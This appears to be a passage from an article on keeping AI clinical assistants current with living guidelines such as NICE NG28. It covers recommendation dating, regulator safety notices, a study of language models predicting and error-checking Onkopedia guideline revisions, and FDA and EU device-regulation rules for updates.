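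"Edition" also means less in a living guideline, because every recommendation has its own date. This is already partly true of NG28. Its advice to offer patients an education programme dates from a 2009 evidence review, while its advice on first treatment dates from 2026. An assistant that labelled both "February 2026" would make the education advice look 17 years newer than it is. The reader needs the dates of both the individual review and the document.

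An operator can build all of this if the publisher provides a good version history and a data feed. NICE provides a dated list of changes, labels on individual recommendations and structured files. If a publisher offers only a PDF that it replaces without comment, the operator has to keep its own copies and compare them to work out the history.

### Notices between editions

Even a living guideline can't include every change immediately. Regulators approve drugs and issue safety warnings on their own schedules, and an operator may want to pass on these approvals and warnings before the guideline includes them.

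NICE itself relies on outside notices. NG28 directs doctors to the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, for advice on monitoring ketones when a patient must interrupt an SGLT-2 inhibitor. It also refers them to the MHRA on pregnancy and contraception for people taking drugs such as semaglutide, and to each drug's official product information for reasons not to prescribe it. The MHRA can change any of this without any change to NG28. An assistant limited to NG28 can pass on these references but can't read the advice or product information itself.

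If the operator adds the MHRA's alerts as a second source, the regulator can take precedence on approval and safe use, and the guideline on which approved drug to choose, as with the German chatbots. The two can still conflict. If the MHRA warned against a drug for people with poor kidney function and NG28 still recommended it for them, the assistant should show the warning first and withhold the recommendation until an expert has reviewed it.

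The software should attach the notice to every recommendation it affects, so that the two always enter the prompt together. This is safer than relying on search to find the notice. An alert about a single brand may share few words with a question about "the first tablet for diabetes", so the assistant could retrieve the recommendation without the warning.

New treatments need the same arrangement. Marshall (2026) reports in *Once-weekly insulin would be 'significant change' for diabetes prescribers* that NICE recommended a once-weekly insulin, efsitora alfa, for type 2 diabetes in final draft guidance in August 2026. NICE had last updated NG28 six months earlier. A notice attached to the recommendations on choosing an insulin could have read "NICE's final draft guidance of 20 August 2026 recommends a weekly insulin; the final decision is pending".

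That notice would be wrong as soon as NICE made its decision. A temporary notice can therefore leave the knowledge base out of date, which is the problem it was meant to solve. It is also easier to forget than a guideline because no publisher will announce a new edition. Each notice needs an owner and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away. If the owner doesn't renew it by then, the software should alert an expert. The software shouldn't delete an expired safety warning automatically, since the danger may well remain.

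### Can language models maintain the guideline?

Knauer and colleagues tested language models on three parts of a publisher's work. They used guidelines from Onkopedia, the portal of the blood and cancer medicine societies in German-speaking countries.

In the first test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high had to predict the new edition of the lymphoma guideline. In August 2025 the models received the 2021 edition and searched the web for newer evidence. The official revision appeared two months later with 30 substantive changes. Counting partial matches as half, the OpenAI model predicted 40% of them and Gemini 37%, a difference of one point out of 30. A third rater, who didn't know which model had made which predictions, gave similar scores.

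The models did best on changes in how doctors classify the disease and on treatments for relapse, but they missed all four changes to radiotherapy. They often treated early results as settled, or presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard in Germany. Gemini's draft had 36 errors, and the OpenAI model's had 62, including 12 studies that don't exist. The OpenAI model stated 13 specific trial results in each half of its draft and got 11 right in the first half and 5 in the second.

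In the second, much narrower test, the models received the names of 80 important studies and had to report ten facts about each, such as the number of patients and the main result. The OpenAI model scored 99.2%. Gemini scored 94.8% with web search and 82.3% without it, while two small open models scored below 20%.

In the third test, Gemini looked for errors in 28 guidelines that Onkopedia had updated in 2025, and the OpenAI model then checked Gemini's list. The models found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline. They also found some errors that could affect patients, including a mistake in the formula for a leukaemia risk score that could make a high-risk patient look low-risk. In another guideline, they flagged text that still described a treatment as off-label after regulators had approved that use. Running the models cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and a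 person needed 10 to 15 minutes to check the results. Nobody searched independently for errors the models had missed, so the share they caught is unknown.

Current models would probably get higher prediction scores, since the two tested were more than a year old by late 2026. The scores also measure agreement with a committee, and Knauer and colleagues accept that some "wrong" predictions may have been valid points the committee overlooked. Still, much of the disagreement came from the committee's caution about new treatments. An operator that let a model use new trials to rewrite recommendations would lose that caution, and the assistant would no longer be grounded in the guideline.

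The other two results are more useful to an operator. Comparing two editions is a narrow task with both texts at hand, so it is more like extracting facts from a paper than writing a guideline, although the study didn't test it. An operator could also run the error check on each new edition before release. If the check finds a wrong formula, the operator should tell the publisher and attach a notice to the text in the meantime. The operator should not correct the text silently, because the assistant would then cite NICE or Onkopedia for words they never published.

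### When new text changes a medical device

Medical device law can also affect how fast an operator updates an assistant. If the assistant qualifies for the US exemption for clinical decision software, the operator can add a new edition of the guideline without a regulator's approval. But the exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot that recommends treatment to patients may need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

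The maker of an FDA-cleared device generally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing the recommended drug might well qualify, even if the code does not change. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes it expects, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

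A plan for a diabetes assistant could cover new editions of one named guideline. Before each release, it could require the assistant to reach a set score on both changed and unchanged advice, and a doctor to sign off. The plan could also cover urgent safety notices, but probably not guidelines for a different disease, because the device would then have a new purpose.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 contained no equivalent plan. If a device needs outside certification, its maker has to tell the certifier, known as a notified body, about any substantial changes it plans, and the certifier decides whether they need a new assessment. It isn't obvious whether adopting a revised guideline is a substantial change or ordinary maintenance. The EU's AI Act is closer to the American approach, because its definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the provider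 planned for in the original assessment.

Prof. Valmed, the certified assistant that answered the neurology questions, has a database that draws on many publishers, so the question of how to certify updates comes up constantly. If its certifier had to approve every new document, the database would soon be out of date. But doctors could learn little from the certificate about the answers they receive if the maker were free to add anything. It seems most practical to certify the updating procedure, including the tests that follow each change. Prof. Valmed scored 76% on the neurology questions with the database it had at the time, so a hospital buying it a year later would need the latest test results.
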